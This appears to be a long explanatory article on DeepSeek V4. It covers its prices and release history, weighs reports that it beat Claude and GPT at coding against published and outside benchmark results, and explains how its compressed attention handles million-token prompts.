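Developers could also pay to use V4 through DeepSeek's API, which lets other programs send text to a model. The AI Track's *DeepSeek V4 Launches With 1M Context and Lower-Cost Claims* lists launch prices of $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro and about $0.28 for V4-Flash. At those prices, writing 100,000 tokens of code would cost about 35 cents with Pro and 3 cents with Flash. The page also lists input prices of $0.14 for Pro and $0.03 for Flash, which are lower than most users would have paid. These look like the rates for cached input, which is text the service has already processed and stored. Song's *DeepSeek unveils 1M-context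 V4 model, open-sources system* gives V4-Flash's cached rate as 0.2 yuan, or about $0.03.

DeepSeek called the release a preview, and The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* described the models as "not final production versions". But anyone could download the files or pay for the API on the first day. In its announcement, DeepSeek also asked people to rely only on its official accounts for news about the company, after months of sharing little information there.

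### The versions that followed

DeepSeek officially released the smaller model, V4-Flash-0731, on 31 July. It has the same structure as the preview, but Crusoe's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, a copy of the model with its description, lists substantially better agent abilities. The cheaper Flash model beat the April preview of the larger V4-Pro in several independent tests, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026).

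V4-Pro-0813 followed on 13 August. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* describes it as the official release that supersedes the preview, with an added module for speculative decoding, in which a small, fast component drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. This saves time when the draft is right. TechNode reported a listed price of $0.87 per million output tokens, a quarter of V4-Pro's launch price. DeepSeek (2026) then announced new rates from 16 August, with off-peak use at half the peak price. Reuters reported that the new rates were increases for both models, so whether V4 was cheap, or had become cheaper, depends on the date.

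On 21 August, DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4-Flash that could process images. It began to replace the V4 family on 10 September with V4.1-Flash, which had a new architecture. It retired V4-Flash the same day and announced that from 14 September it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready (DeepSeek, 2026). The official V4-Pro had been available through DeepSeek's API for 32 days. People who had downloaded it could keep using it.

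The new model's off-peak price per million tokens was 4 yuan for output and 0.02 yuan for cached input, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). Output cost about twice as much as it had with V4-Flash in April, and cached input cost a tenth as much. Agents reread the same files and instructions many times, so cached input can make up much of their cost. On 17 October, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017, an update to the trained parameters that vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* describes as minor. DeepSeek's list of releases, which runs to 13 November, does not include a V4.1-Pro.

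### Which date counts as the release

The best date for scoring the January forecast is 24 April. DeepSeek's model card gives it as the release date, and the public could use both models from then on. DeepSeek also began using V4-Flash to answer existing customers' requests to its older general model names, "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner", which is another reason to count V4 as released.

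The mid-February forecast was wrong on any reasonable choice of release date. The Information wrote about a launch, so the first public release is the date to compare, even though DeepSeek did not consider V4 finished until the summer. The official versions came 164 days after the Lunar New Year for V4-Flash and 177 for V4-Pro, so using those dates would make the forecast less accurate. Using an earlier date, such as the handover to Huawei or the appearance of Expert Mode on 8 April, would count a private test or a guess as a public release.

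The choice of version matters more for the coding claim, because further training changed V4's scores between April and August while its size and context window stayed the same. The preview is the closest public version to whatever DeepSeek's staff tested in January. Using the August model to judge their results would credit them with months of later work.

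## The claim that V4 beat Claude and GPT at coding

DeepSeek did not repeat the January claim when it released V4. In its announcement of 24 April, DeepSeek (2026) called V4-Pro the best open model at agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job over many steps, editing files and running commands. It described V4-Pro's overall performance as "rivaling" that of the top closed models. The technical report, *DeepSeek V4*, rated the model slightly below the best closed ones on public tests of agents. The Information's sources were describing an earlier comparison, so they could still have been right, depending on which Claude and GPT models and which test they meant.

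### The Claude and GPT models of early January

The strongest of the "existing models" in The Information's report were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. AI Insight Log's *DeepSeek V4 Benchmark Leak Fuels Talk of a New Coding King* lists their SWE-bench Verified scores as 80.9% and 80.0%, respectively. Anthropic also sold two cheaper models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had been out since August.

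Most of DeepSeek's published comparisons for V4 are with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are too recent to have been in the January tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote on 1 May that both models had come out about two months earlier (CAISI, 2026). When V4 came out, Anthropic and OpenAI had already replaced them with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

The name "Claude" covers models of very different ability. On a coding test that DeepSeek later published, Haiku 4.5 solved 13% of the tasks and Opus 4.5 solved up to 73%, so a new model could easily beat one Claude and lose to another. The staff may have used Sonnet 4.5, since DeepSeek had compared V3.2 with Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in December, not with the newer Opus 4.5. If they used the same two models in their first tests of V4, they were comparing it with weaker models than the best of the time.

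### A test built from DeepSeek's own work

*DeepSeek V4* describes a small benchmark that is the closest thing DeepSeek has published to the January tests. The company collected about 200 difficult tasks from the daily work of more than 50 of its engineers, including adding features, fixing bugs, reorganising code and finding the causes of faults. The code used languages and tools including Rust, C++, CUDA and PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. Each task came with the original code, an environment to run it in and a human-written scoring guide. DeepSeek kept 30 tasks after what it called "rigorous quality filtering".

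*DeepSeek V4* gives the results as percentages. The task counts below are the only whole numbers out of 30 that round to them.

| Model | Pass rate | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 14 |
| V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | 67% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | 73% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 80% | 24 |

"Thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it answers. V4-Pro used its highest reasoning setting and still passed one task fewer than Opus 4.5 did with thinking turned off.

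These results include no GPT model, so they cannot support the January claim that V4 beat GPT at coding. They support the claim that V4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, but weigh slightly against the claim that it beat Claude Opus 4.5.

The tasks should have suited V4, because they came from DeepSeek's own engineers. The filter could also have raised V4's score if it dropped tasks because V4 had failed them in a puzzling way, and not only because their instructions were unclear. But DeepSeek published a table in which its model loses to three versions of Claude, and a company trying to flatter its product would probably have left those columns out.

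DeepSeek's announcement on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, gave a similar ranking. Hwang of DigitalToday, relaying the Wall Street Journal, wrote that the company said V4-Pro was better to use than Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.6 without thinking, but did not match Opus 4.6 with thinking. The newsletter handyai, in *Model Drop*, translates the last part as "still a gap to Opus 4.6 thinking". The comparison with Opus 4.6 without thinking is a little more favorable to V4 than the published test, which has no result for that setting and describes V4 as approaching Opus 4.5.

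### How much 30 tasks can show

A different set of 30 tasks from the same engineers would have given different scores. A standard way to estimate how different is the Wilson interval. For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, it runs between the two values of

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 20/30 and *n* = 30, the interval runs from about 49% to 81%. All three Opus scores fall inside it. Sonnet 4.5's own interval runs from about 30% to 64%, so even these two overlap.

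Checking whether the intervals overlap is a crude test here, because all the models attempted the same tasks. A better test counts only the tasks that one model passed and the other failed. V4 passed six more tasks than Sonnet 4.5. If V4 passed everything Sonnet passed and six more, that would be fairly good evidence that it was better. Between equally good models, each of those six tasks would be a coin toss, and all six would go to the same model only about 3% of the time. If V4 instead passed ten tasks that Sonnet failed, and Sonnet passed four that V4 failed, the lead would still be six, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The published totals fit both cases. DeepSeek wrote that V4-Pro "significantly outperforms" Sonnet 4.5, which is true of the size of the gap, but the gap may not be statistically significant.

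Opus 4.6 Thinking beat V4 by four tasks. Even if Opus won every task on which they differed, two equally good models would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight. The one-task gap between V4 and Opus 4.5 is even weaker evidence. A tester would need roughly 3,000 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 67% and 70%, assuming the models' results are independent. The test therefore puts V4 near Opus 4.5 but can't establish which is better, and a similar test in January couldn't have done so either.

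The Information did not say how many tasks the earlier tests in January included, so they may have been even smaller or much larger. Its sources could have heard a lead of two or three tasks out of 30 described as "V4 beats Claude".

### What DeepSeek's staff thought

DeepSeek also surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers who had used V4-Pro for agentic coding in their daily work. It asked whether the model was ready to be their default and main coding model, compared with other leading models. Of the respondents, 52% said yes, 39% leaned towards yes, and fewer than 9% said no. They found V4-Pro satisfactory on most tasks, but complained that it made trivial mistakes, misread vague requests, and occasionally overthought.

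The survey's respondents knew the model well, and working with it for weeks would reveal faults that a 30-task test misses. But they were judging their employer's product, and the question was about readiness, a lower standard than being the best. An engineer might well choose a slightly weaker model that runs on the company's own machines and keeps its code private. So the survey makes it believable that people inside DeepSeek were enthusiastic about V4's coding, as The Information's sources were, but it doesn't show that V4 was better than Claude or GPT.

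### Public tests at release

On public tests, DeepSeek compared V4-Pro with the strongest models it had results for, all released after the January report. A dash means DeepSeek gave no score.

| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (% solved) | 93.5 | 88.8 | – | 91.7 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 3206 | – | 3168 | 3052 |
| SWE-bench Verified (% resolved) | 80.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.6 |
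| SWE-bench Pro (% resolved) | 55.4 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (% resolved) | 76.2 | 77.5 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (% completed) | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |

V4 did best on contest problems. It had the top score on LiveCodeBench and the top rating on Codeforces, where DeepSeek said it would rank 23rd among human competitors. But its Codeforces lead over GPT-5.4 was only 38 points, so V4 should finish ahead in about 55% of contests.

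DeepSeek's Codeforces test is also an internal benchmark, although the problems are public. The company took 114 problems from 14 top-division contests held between May and November 2025 and had experts write test cases for them. V4 wrote 32 solutions to each problem. DeepSeek then drew ten at random and treated them, in random order, as successive submissions. For a solved problem, V4 received the median score of the people who had solved it after the same number of failed attempts. DeepSeek added up the scores for each contest, worked out where V4 would have placed, converted the place into a rating and averaged the ratings over the 14 contests. All the contests were over by January, so DeepSeek could have been using this test when its staff spoke to The Information. The newest problems were about five months old when V4 came out, and some may have been in its training data.

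V4 was level with its rivals on software repair. On SWE-bench Verified, it and Opus 4.6 differed by one problem out of 500. Compared with the January models, V4 was 0.3 points behind Opus 4.5 and 0.6 ahead of GPT-5.2, and chance alone could explain either difference. On the longer repairs in SWE-bench Pro, V4 trailed both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by about two points.

On Terminal-Bench, V4 completed more tasks than Opus 4.6 but scored 7.2 points below GPT-5.4. Some environments in the original test are faulty, and DeepSeek reported a score of about 72% for V4 on a checked subset. That score is not comparable with the rivals' scores on the full test.

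DeepSeek ran V4's software tasks in its own framework, which gave the model a command line and a file-editing tool. V4 could take up to 500 steps and use up to 512,000 tokens of context. These limits are generous, so a developer who wants a quick, cheap answer would not always get the published performance. With reasoning switched off, V4-Pro's score fell from 80.6% to 73.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from 93.5% to 56.8% on LiveCodeBench. Software repair may suffer less because the model can run the tests, read the errors and try again, while a contest puzzle often requires it to work out an idea before writing any code.

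The smaller V4-Flash came close at its highest reasoning setting, scoring 79.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 91.6% on LiveCodeBench, but it scored only 56.9% on Terminal-Bench. If the January tests used the smaller model, as reports of an early small version might suggest, the results would have depended even more on the kind of task.

### The base model's mixed coding results

Post-training seems to have contributed a lot to these scores. Before it, V4's base model was worse than V3.2's on one of the two coding tests that DeepSeek listed in its model card:

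| Test of the base model | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (% solved) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| HumanEval (% solved) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |

HumanEval tests models on writing short, self-contained functions. BigCodeBench has more complicated instructions and requires the model to combine functions from many existing software libraries, which is closer to ordinary programming. A model can write a sorting function well and still use the wrong data format for a charting library.

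*DeepSeek V4 Benchmarks* (2026), a set of notes on the model's scores, speculates that a change in the mix of training data might explain the fall on BigCodeBench. DeepSeek described V4-Pro's base model as having "near-universal dominance" over the older one, and BigCodeBench is one of the few exceptions. The fall matters little to someone using the finished model, which went through far more training on code afterwards. But it means the larger new base model did not start out better at every kind of coding, and a tester who tried an early version in January could have found it strong or disappointing depending on the test.

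### Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5

By 24 April, V4 had newer rivals than those in DeepSeek's tables. Codersera's *DeepSeek V4 vs Claude Opus 4.7*, which collects the companies' own figures, gives Opus 4.7 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, seven points above V4-Pro. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.7 led by nearly nine points, 64.3% to 55.4%. Both leads are much larger than the differences between V4 and Opus 4.6.

Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) tried all three models for the research firm SemiAnalysis and published their findings in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* on the day V4 was released. They judged GPT-5.5 "materially better at some tasks than all other models". This was their opinion from using the models, not the result of a controlled test, but it agrees with what CAISI measured a week later.

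### Tests by outsiders

CAISI tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks, including two for software engineering, across five fields. It ran a downloaded copy of the model on Nvidia chips with the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check its set-up, it first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published science scores. It also chose the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look weak.

The two coding tests were SWE-bench Verified and CAISI's own PortBench. In PortBench, the model has to rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language. CAISI has not published the tasks, so V4 is unlikely to have seen them in training.

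| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% | 73% |
| PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% | 41% |

V4 did far worse on PortBench, the hidden test. It scored 16 points below Opus 4.6, which it had matched in DeepSeek's own repair results, and only three points above GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model.

V4's SWE-bench score was also 6.6 points lower than the one DeepSeek had reported, while Opus 4.6 lost only 1.8 points. CAISI warned that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other people's because of differences in instructions, framework and token budget. These differences may have hurt V4 more because DeepSeek had presumably developed it alongside its own framework, and CAISI used a general-purpose one with a tighter budget. But a developer who uses V4 in another company's coding tool is closer to CAISI's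 position than to DeepSeek's.

To combine the nine benchmarks, CAISI used a statistical model from educational testing. It gives each AI model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and sets the chance of success at

P(success) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ) )

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted all the results, then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI concluded that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but that it was roughly eight months behind the leading American models because it performed about as well as GPT-5.

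DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of three to six months, based on reasoning tests. Anthropic and OpenAI released Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 three to six months before V4 came out, so by DeepSeek's estimate V4 was about level with the best models of early January, while by CAISI's it was already behind them. CAISI's figure cannot settle the coding question alone, because it also covers mathematics, science, security and abstract puzzles, and some of V4's worst losses were outside software. PortBench also calls for some caution, because CAISI belongs to a government that treats Chinese AI as a competitor, and outsiders cannot inspect CAISI's hidden tasks or DeepSeek's. Still, CAISI had no model of its own in the comparison, and its method leaves less room for favouritism than a test built from one company's work.

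The testing firm Artificial Analysis found a smaller gap than CAISI did. In its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), V4-Pro had 52 points, compared with 57 for Opus 4.7 and 60 for GPT-5.5. Like CAISI's scale, its index measures more than coding. Both outside groups placed V4 below the best Claude and GPT models of April.

### The August versions

V4's coding scores rose steeply with the official releases of the summer. DeepSeek's results, which NVIDIA reproduced on its page for V4-Pro-0813, include three public coding tests and two internal ones:

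| Test | V4-Pro preview | V4-Flash-0731 | V4-Pro-0813 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.1 | 82.7 | 87.9 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| DeepSWE | 12.8 | 54.4 | 62.7 | 58.0 | 70.0 |
| NL2Repo | 38.5 | 54.2 | 61.5 | 69.7 | – |
| DSBench-FullStack (internal) | 41.8 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 71.6 | 77.2 |
| DSBench-Hard (internal) | 31.1 | 59.6 | 67.2 | 71.7 | 68.3 |

V4-Pro improved most on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, where it went from solving about one task in eight to more than three in five. Its score on NL2Repo, in which a model builds a whole software project from a written description, rose by 23 points. The official V4-Pro beat Opus 4.8 on two of the five tests and trailed it on the other three, in one case by only half a point. Claude Fable 5 beat V4-Pro on all four tests for which Fable 5 had a score, though by only a tenth of a point on Terminal-Bench.

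DeepSeek ran the public tests in its own software, DeepSeek Harness, at the highest reasoning setting. DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases V4-Pro-0813 and open sources Harness v0.1* notes that DeepSeek's figures for rival models do not always match the figures published by the companies that make them, and recommends using DeepSeek's results mainly to compare versions of V4 with each other. The gains between versions of V4 are too large to be explained by a small difference in settings.

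Outside tests confirmed at least part of the improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave V4-Flash-0731 a score of 50 on its index, ten points more than the April version of Flash and six more than the V4-Pro preview. That implies a score of 44 for the preview, which had scored 52 in April. The scale must therefore have changed, and only comparisons from the same date are useful. In August, it-daily's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) reported a score of 53 for the official V4-Pro. Artificial Analysis later showed 23 for the same model, apparently after another change of scale.

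The preview's scores in this table also make its April results look less impressive. It had matched Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are public and resemble the tasks DeepSeek used for training. On DeepSWE, it solved 12.8%, while the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 solved 46.2%. GLM-5.2 came out in June, after two more months of development, but a gap this large suggests that the preview's skill at software repair carried over poorly to some other kinds of engineering work. CAISI's PortBench result suggests the same.

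The August results are relevant to the January claim mostly because they show how fast a model's coding can change. V4's basic design was the same in April and August, but about 16 weeks of further work raised its score on one of DeepSeek's own tests from 31.1% to 67.2%. The version that staff tested in January was 15 weeks older than the preview, so it was probably weaker, perhaps much weaker, though it is impossible to tell by how much from the final scores.

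### When the January claim would be true

The two sources could have meant several different things, and the published evidence gives a different answer for each:

| What the claim may have meant | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| V4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | DeepSeek's public scores, and its engineers' tasks for Sonnet | Probably true |
| V4 beat Claude and GPT at contest problems | LiveCodeBench and DeepSeek's Codeforces test | Probably true |
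| V4 beat Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at coding in general | SWE-bench Verified, the engineers' tasks and CAISI's evaluation | Not shown, and doubtful |
| V4 would beat the best models on sale at its release | Scores of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | False |
| V4 won on an unpublished test | None | Untestable |

The V4 preview's coding scores support the first reading. They were higher than DeepSeek's December figures for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, Codeforces, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. On SWE-bench Verified, V4 solved 80.6% of the problems, against 77.2% for Sonnet and 74.9% for GPT-5. The margins on the other three benchmarks were larger, though the problems or settings may have changed since December. CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5 overall, which makes the claim about GPT less certain.

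The contest reading also fits the phrase "internal benchmarks", since DeepSeek calls its Codeforces test internal. V4 was rated higher there than GPT-5.4, which is newer than any model OpenAI sold in January. DeepSeek published no rating for Opus 4.5, but Claude models had done badly on Codeforces before, and Sonnet 4.5 was rated 1480 in December. If this was the test, both sources could have been right about the scores but given a misleading impression of how V4 would handle everyday programming.

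Most readers would have understood the claim in the third way, as a general lead over the best models then available. By the standard set out earlier, V4 needed to win most public coding tests, including software repair. It was probably ahead on contests, and its result against Opus 4.6 suggests that it would also have beaten Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. But it was only level on repair, finished just behind Opus 4.5 on tasks from DeepSeek's own offices, and did worse when outsiders tested it. It is harder to tell whether V4 beat GPT-5.2, because DeepSeek published few direct comparisons. DeepSeek did say that V4 was better on standard reasoning tests, in which it included contest programming.

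The sources did not predict the fourth result, so it would be unfair to count V4's losses to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 against them. Retellings that left out the words "existing" and "initial" encouraged that comparison.

The January claim may have been based on an unpublished test. DeepSeek has disclosed at least three internal sets of software tasks since April, and the results differ considerably between them. The preview passed 67% of the 30 engineers' tasks but scored only 31.1 on DSBench-Hard. The January tests could have been an early form of one of these sets or a set DeepSeek has since discarded.

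The model tested in January may also have differed from the one released. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists from V4's base model, including one for coding and one for agent work. It then trained a single model to reproduce their abilities by having it write answers and moving its probabilities for each token towards those of the relevant specialist. If staff tested the coding specialist in January, before this last step, their scores came from a model that DeepSeek never released. A specialist can be better in its own field than the general model that learns from it, so the claim could have been true of the coding specialist even if the preview did not beat Claude and GPT.

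## The claim about very long coding prompts

V4 accepts one million tokens of text, about eight times V3.2's limit of 128,000. The Information reported in January that V4 had made progress with very long coding prompts, and in terms of capacity that was right. But a large context window is of little use to a developer if filling it costs too much or if the model fails to use much of the text. V4's new attention mechanism lowers the cost. Tests published since April give some idea of how well the model uses long texts, though few of them involve code.

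### Why long prompts are costly

A codebase of 1,048,576 tokens, about the size of V4's window, is eight times as long as one of 131,072 tokens, about the size of V3.2's. The work of ordinary attention grows with the square of the length, so the longer codebase needs about 64 times as many comparisons. The KV cache grows only in proportion to the length, but eight times as much cache still has to fit in the chips' memory, alongside the model and other users' caches.

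A large cache also slows the model's writing, because the chips read it again for every new token. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Qwen model from Alibaba with 17 billion active parameters. At a million tokens, the chips load 15 gigabytes of cache for each token the model writes, roughly as much data as the active parameters. A service can load the parameters once and use them for many customers at once, but each customer has a separate cache. The researchers estimate that in a busy service handling million-token texts, models with full attention spend over 94% of each step reading caches.

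V3.2's sparse attention left the cache at full length, and its indexer still had to scan all of it. Ho and colleagues criticise all such methods for this scan, which grows with the length of the text. In V4, DeepSeek shortened the cache.

### Compressed Sparse Attention

About half of V4's layers use Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA). A CSA layer merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one, scores the merged entries with an indexer, and reads only the highest-scoring ones.

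The merging comes first. The layer computes two possible cache entries for each token, Cᵃ and Cᵇ, along with two sets of scores, Zᵃ and Zᵇ. Learned matrices produce all four from the token's current vector. According to *DeepSeek V4*, merged entry number *i* is then

C(i) = Σ Sᵃ(j) ⊙ Cᵃ(j) + Σ Sᵇ(j) ⊙ Cᵇ(j)

The first sum runs over the four tokens of group *i* and the second over the four tokens of the group before it. The symbol ⊙ means that the layer multiplies two vectors number by number. The weights come from the scores:

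[ Sᵃ ; Sᵇ ] = softmax( [ Zᵃ + Bᵃ ; Zᵇ + Bᵇ ] )

Bᵃ and Bᵇ are learned adjustments for a token's place in its group. The softmax function turns the eight adjusted scores into positive weights that add up to one. If one token scores 3 and the other seven score 0, the first gets a weight of 74% and the others get just under 4% each.

An entry is a list of 512 numbers, and the layer computes a separate set of eight weights for each number. This makes merging more flexible than averaging. In a line such as "discount = 0.15", some of the numbers could come mostly from the name and others mostly from the value.

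There is one entry for every four tokens, but each entry draws on eight, so neighbouring entries overlap. Each token contributes to its own group's entry through Cᵃ and to the next group's entry through Cᵇ. If a function name is split across two adjacent groups, one entry still draws on both parts.

Next, the indexer scores the merged entries with the same formula that V3.2 used to score single tokens. The indexer has 64 heads, and the layer makes its small keys by the same kind of merging. V4-Pro keeps the 1,024 entries with the highest scores and V4-Flash keeps 512, while V3.2 kept 2,048 single tokens. V4-Pro's 1,024 entries stand for at least 4,096 tokens, so each of its CSA layers draws on at least twice as much text as a V3.2 layer did while reading half as many entries.

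DeepSeek also made the indexer's arithmetic less precise, training V4 to do the comparisons with four-bit numbers and to round the final scores. The rounding doubled the speed of the selection step, which still found 99.7% of the entries it would have chosen without rounding.

In the last step, the layer compares the current token's queries with the selected entries and combines the entries according to how well they match. For head *h* and entry *j*, the weight is

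a(h, j) = exp( z(h, j) ) / ( Σₖ exp( z(h, k) ) + exp( z′(h) ) )

where *z* is the strength of the match and *z′* is a learned number. In ordinary attention the denominator has no *z′* term, so the weights always add up to one and a head has to spread its attention over the selected entries even when none of them is relevant. The extra term lets the total fall close to zero.

Each entry serves as both key and value, which halves the storage but complicates how V4 tracks position. V4 rotates part of each key and query through an angle that depends on the token's position, so a match between them depends only on how far apart the tokens are. But when the rotated key is also the value, its absolute position leaks into the result. V4 corrects this by rotating the output back by the angle for the current token's position. vLLM gives a short proof that this leaves only the distance between the tokens.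 Without this step, the model might process the same function differently at the top of a prompt and 500,000 tokens further down.

### Heavily Compressed Attention

V4's other layers use Heavily Compressed Attention, or HCA, which merges 128 tokens into each entry:

C(i) = Σ S(j) ⊙ C(j), with S = softmax( Z + B )

The sum runs over the 128 tokens of group *i*. Each token has only one possible entry and one set of scores, and the groups do not overlap. HCA has no indexer because, after this much merging, the text is short enough for the layer to read every entry.

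At roughly ten tokens a line, 128 tokens is about a dozen lines of code. An HCA layer represents all of them in 512 numbers.

### The last 128 tokens

Both kinds of layer also read the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed. This span is called a sliding window because it moves forward with each new token.

V4 needs the window because a token may use only what came before it. A merged entry combines several tokens, so the model can't read it until the whole group is finished. Otherwise, during training, the model could see the later tokens it is supposed to predict. Without the window, according to vLLM, an HCA layer would have nothing to read until token 128, when its first entry becomes available. Further into the text, the model would be unable to see up to 127 of the latest tokens, which are often the ones that matter most. To close a bracket, for example, it needs the exact tokens it has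 just written.

### Why the two types alternate

V4-Pro has 61 layers. The first two use HCA and the rest alternate between CSA and HCA, for a total of 30 CSA and 31 HCA layers. V4-Flash has 43 layers, and its first two use only the sliding window.

Sebastian Raschka's contrast is that CSA keeps more entries and reads a selection of them, while HCA keeps far fewer and reads them all. Each makes up for a weakness in the other. A CSA layer can find the line that sets a discount if the indexer ranks it highly enough. It is less suited to a question such as whether a project checks the user's permissions every time it opens a file, because the answer might depend on several thousand places and the layer can read only 1,024 entries for each token it processes. An HCA layer covers all those places at once, but in so little detail that it might capture that a passage deals with refunds and lose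 whether the rate is 0.15 or 0.51. Because the layers pass their results on, a later CSA layer can retrieve more detail about something that an HCA layer has picked up roughly.

That explanation follows from the design, but DeepSeek's published scores do not separate the contribution of each type. In an article also called *DeepSeek V4*, Hugging Face, the site that hosts V4's files, similarly argues that different layers develop different patterns of attention, so using one mechanism for all of them would waste capacity. Another reason is that an HCA layer needs less memory and computation than a CSA layer, because it stores one thirty-second as many merged entries and has no indexer to run.

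Designs without alternation can also work, though. In September, DeepSeek dropped HCA from V4.1-Flash, which uses a revised form of CSA in all but two of its layers. The revised form merges only two tokens at a time, or none, and saves memory by letting several layers share one cache. It keeps more detail about each token than V4's CSA does, so its success doesn't show that V4 could have done without HCA. In April, DeepSeek had described V4's design as "relatively complex" and explained that it had kept many previously tested parts to reduce risk.

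### A text of 1,048,576 tokens

The table shows how many entries one layer handles to produce the next token when a developer fills V4-Pro's window with 1,048,576 tokens, or about 100,000 lines of code. The V3.2 column is hypothetical, because that model accepts at most 128,000 tokens.

| | V3.2 layer | CSA layer | HCA layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries covering the whole text | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 8,192 |
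| Entries the indexer scores | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | None |
| Entries the attention step reads | 2,048 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Recent tokens it also reads | None | 128 | 128 |

A CSA layer reads one merged entry in 256. In the earlier double-payment example, it can use the faulty line in the third file only if its indexer ranks that line among the top 1,024 of 262,144 entries. Otherwise the layer misses the line, but the next CSA layer has its own indexer and makes a new selection.

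V4 reads more entries in the attention step than V3.2 would. A CSA layer and an HCA layer together read 9,472, counting the recent tokens, while two V3.2 layers would read 4,096. But V4 does less work in the indexer, where the two V4 layers score 262,144 entries, an eighth of the nearly 2.1 million that two V3.2 layers would score. The number of stored entries falls by almost as much.

Merging makes the work for each new token grow much more slowly as the text gets longer, but it still grows. If V4 accepted two million tokens, its indexers would have to score twice as many entries as at one million, and its HCA layers would have to read twice as many.

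### How much cheaper V4 is

In *DeepSeek V4*, DeepSeek estimates what the next token costs at the end of a million-token text, as a share of what it would cost with V3.2:

| Compared with V3.2 at one million tokens | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per token | 27% | 10% |
| Size of the KV cache | 10% | 7% |

These figures are calculations, and DeepSeek could not have checked them against a working product because V3.2 never offered a million-token window. They also apply only to very long texts. V4-Pro uses about a third more parameters per token than V3.2, so it may well need more computation than V3.2 on a prompt of a few hundred words, where attention is a small part of the work.

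Outsiders have confirmed the general picture. vLLM's developers calculated from the published design that V4-Pro's cache is 8.7 times smaller than V3.2's would be, which is close to DeepSeek's figure of ten. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* reports speed tests by the developers of SGLang, another open-source program for running language models. Lengthening the text from 4,000 to 900,000 tokens slowed V4's writing from 199 to 180 tokens a second on one type of Nvidia chip and from 266 to 240 on another, both drops of less than 10%. These figures don't include the time the model takes to process the prompt before it starts writing, which a developer who pastes in 900,000 tokens also has to wait for.

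These speeds also depend on well-designed software. After the indexer scores 262,144 entries, the software has to pick out the best ones. LMSYS found that a simple method could take more than 100 microseconds, longer than either the scoring or the attention step that followed, so it wrote one that takes about 15. LMSYS also moved the CSA entries that the model wasn't using from the graphics chips to the computer's ordinary memory, which raised the amount of long-text work the system could handle by up to three times.

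Together AI, a company that runs models for customers, had more trouble at first. Its early version of V4 needed slightly more memory per token than its V3 set-up because the software kept uncompressed entries for the whole text, although each layer's sliding window needs only the last 128 tokens. This cancelled the saving from CSA and HCA. According to DeepSeek, if a service saves the uncompressed entries for every token, they take up about eight times as much space as the compressed ones.

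The problem matters most when a developer asks a second question about the same files. DeepSeek saves the compressed entries on disk so that V4 doesn't have to process the files again in full. One of its methods recomputes the uncompressed entries instead of saving them. V4-Pro has 61 layers, and each layer's window depends on the 128 tokens before it in the layer below, so the model has to reprocess the last 7,808 tokens (61 × 128), less than 1% of a million-token prompt.

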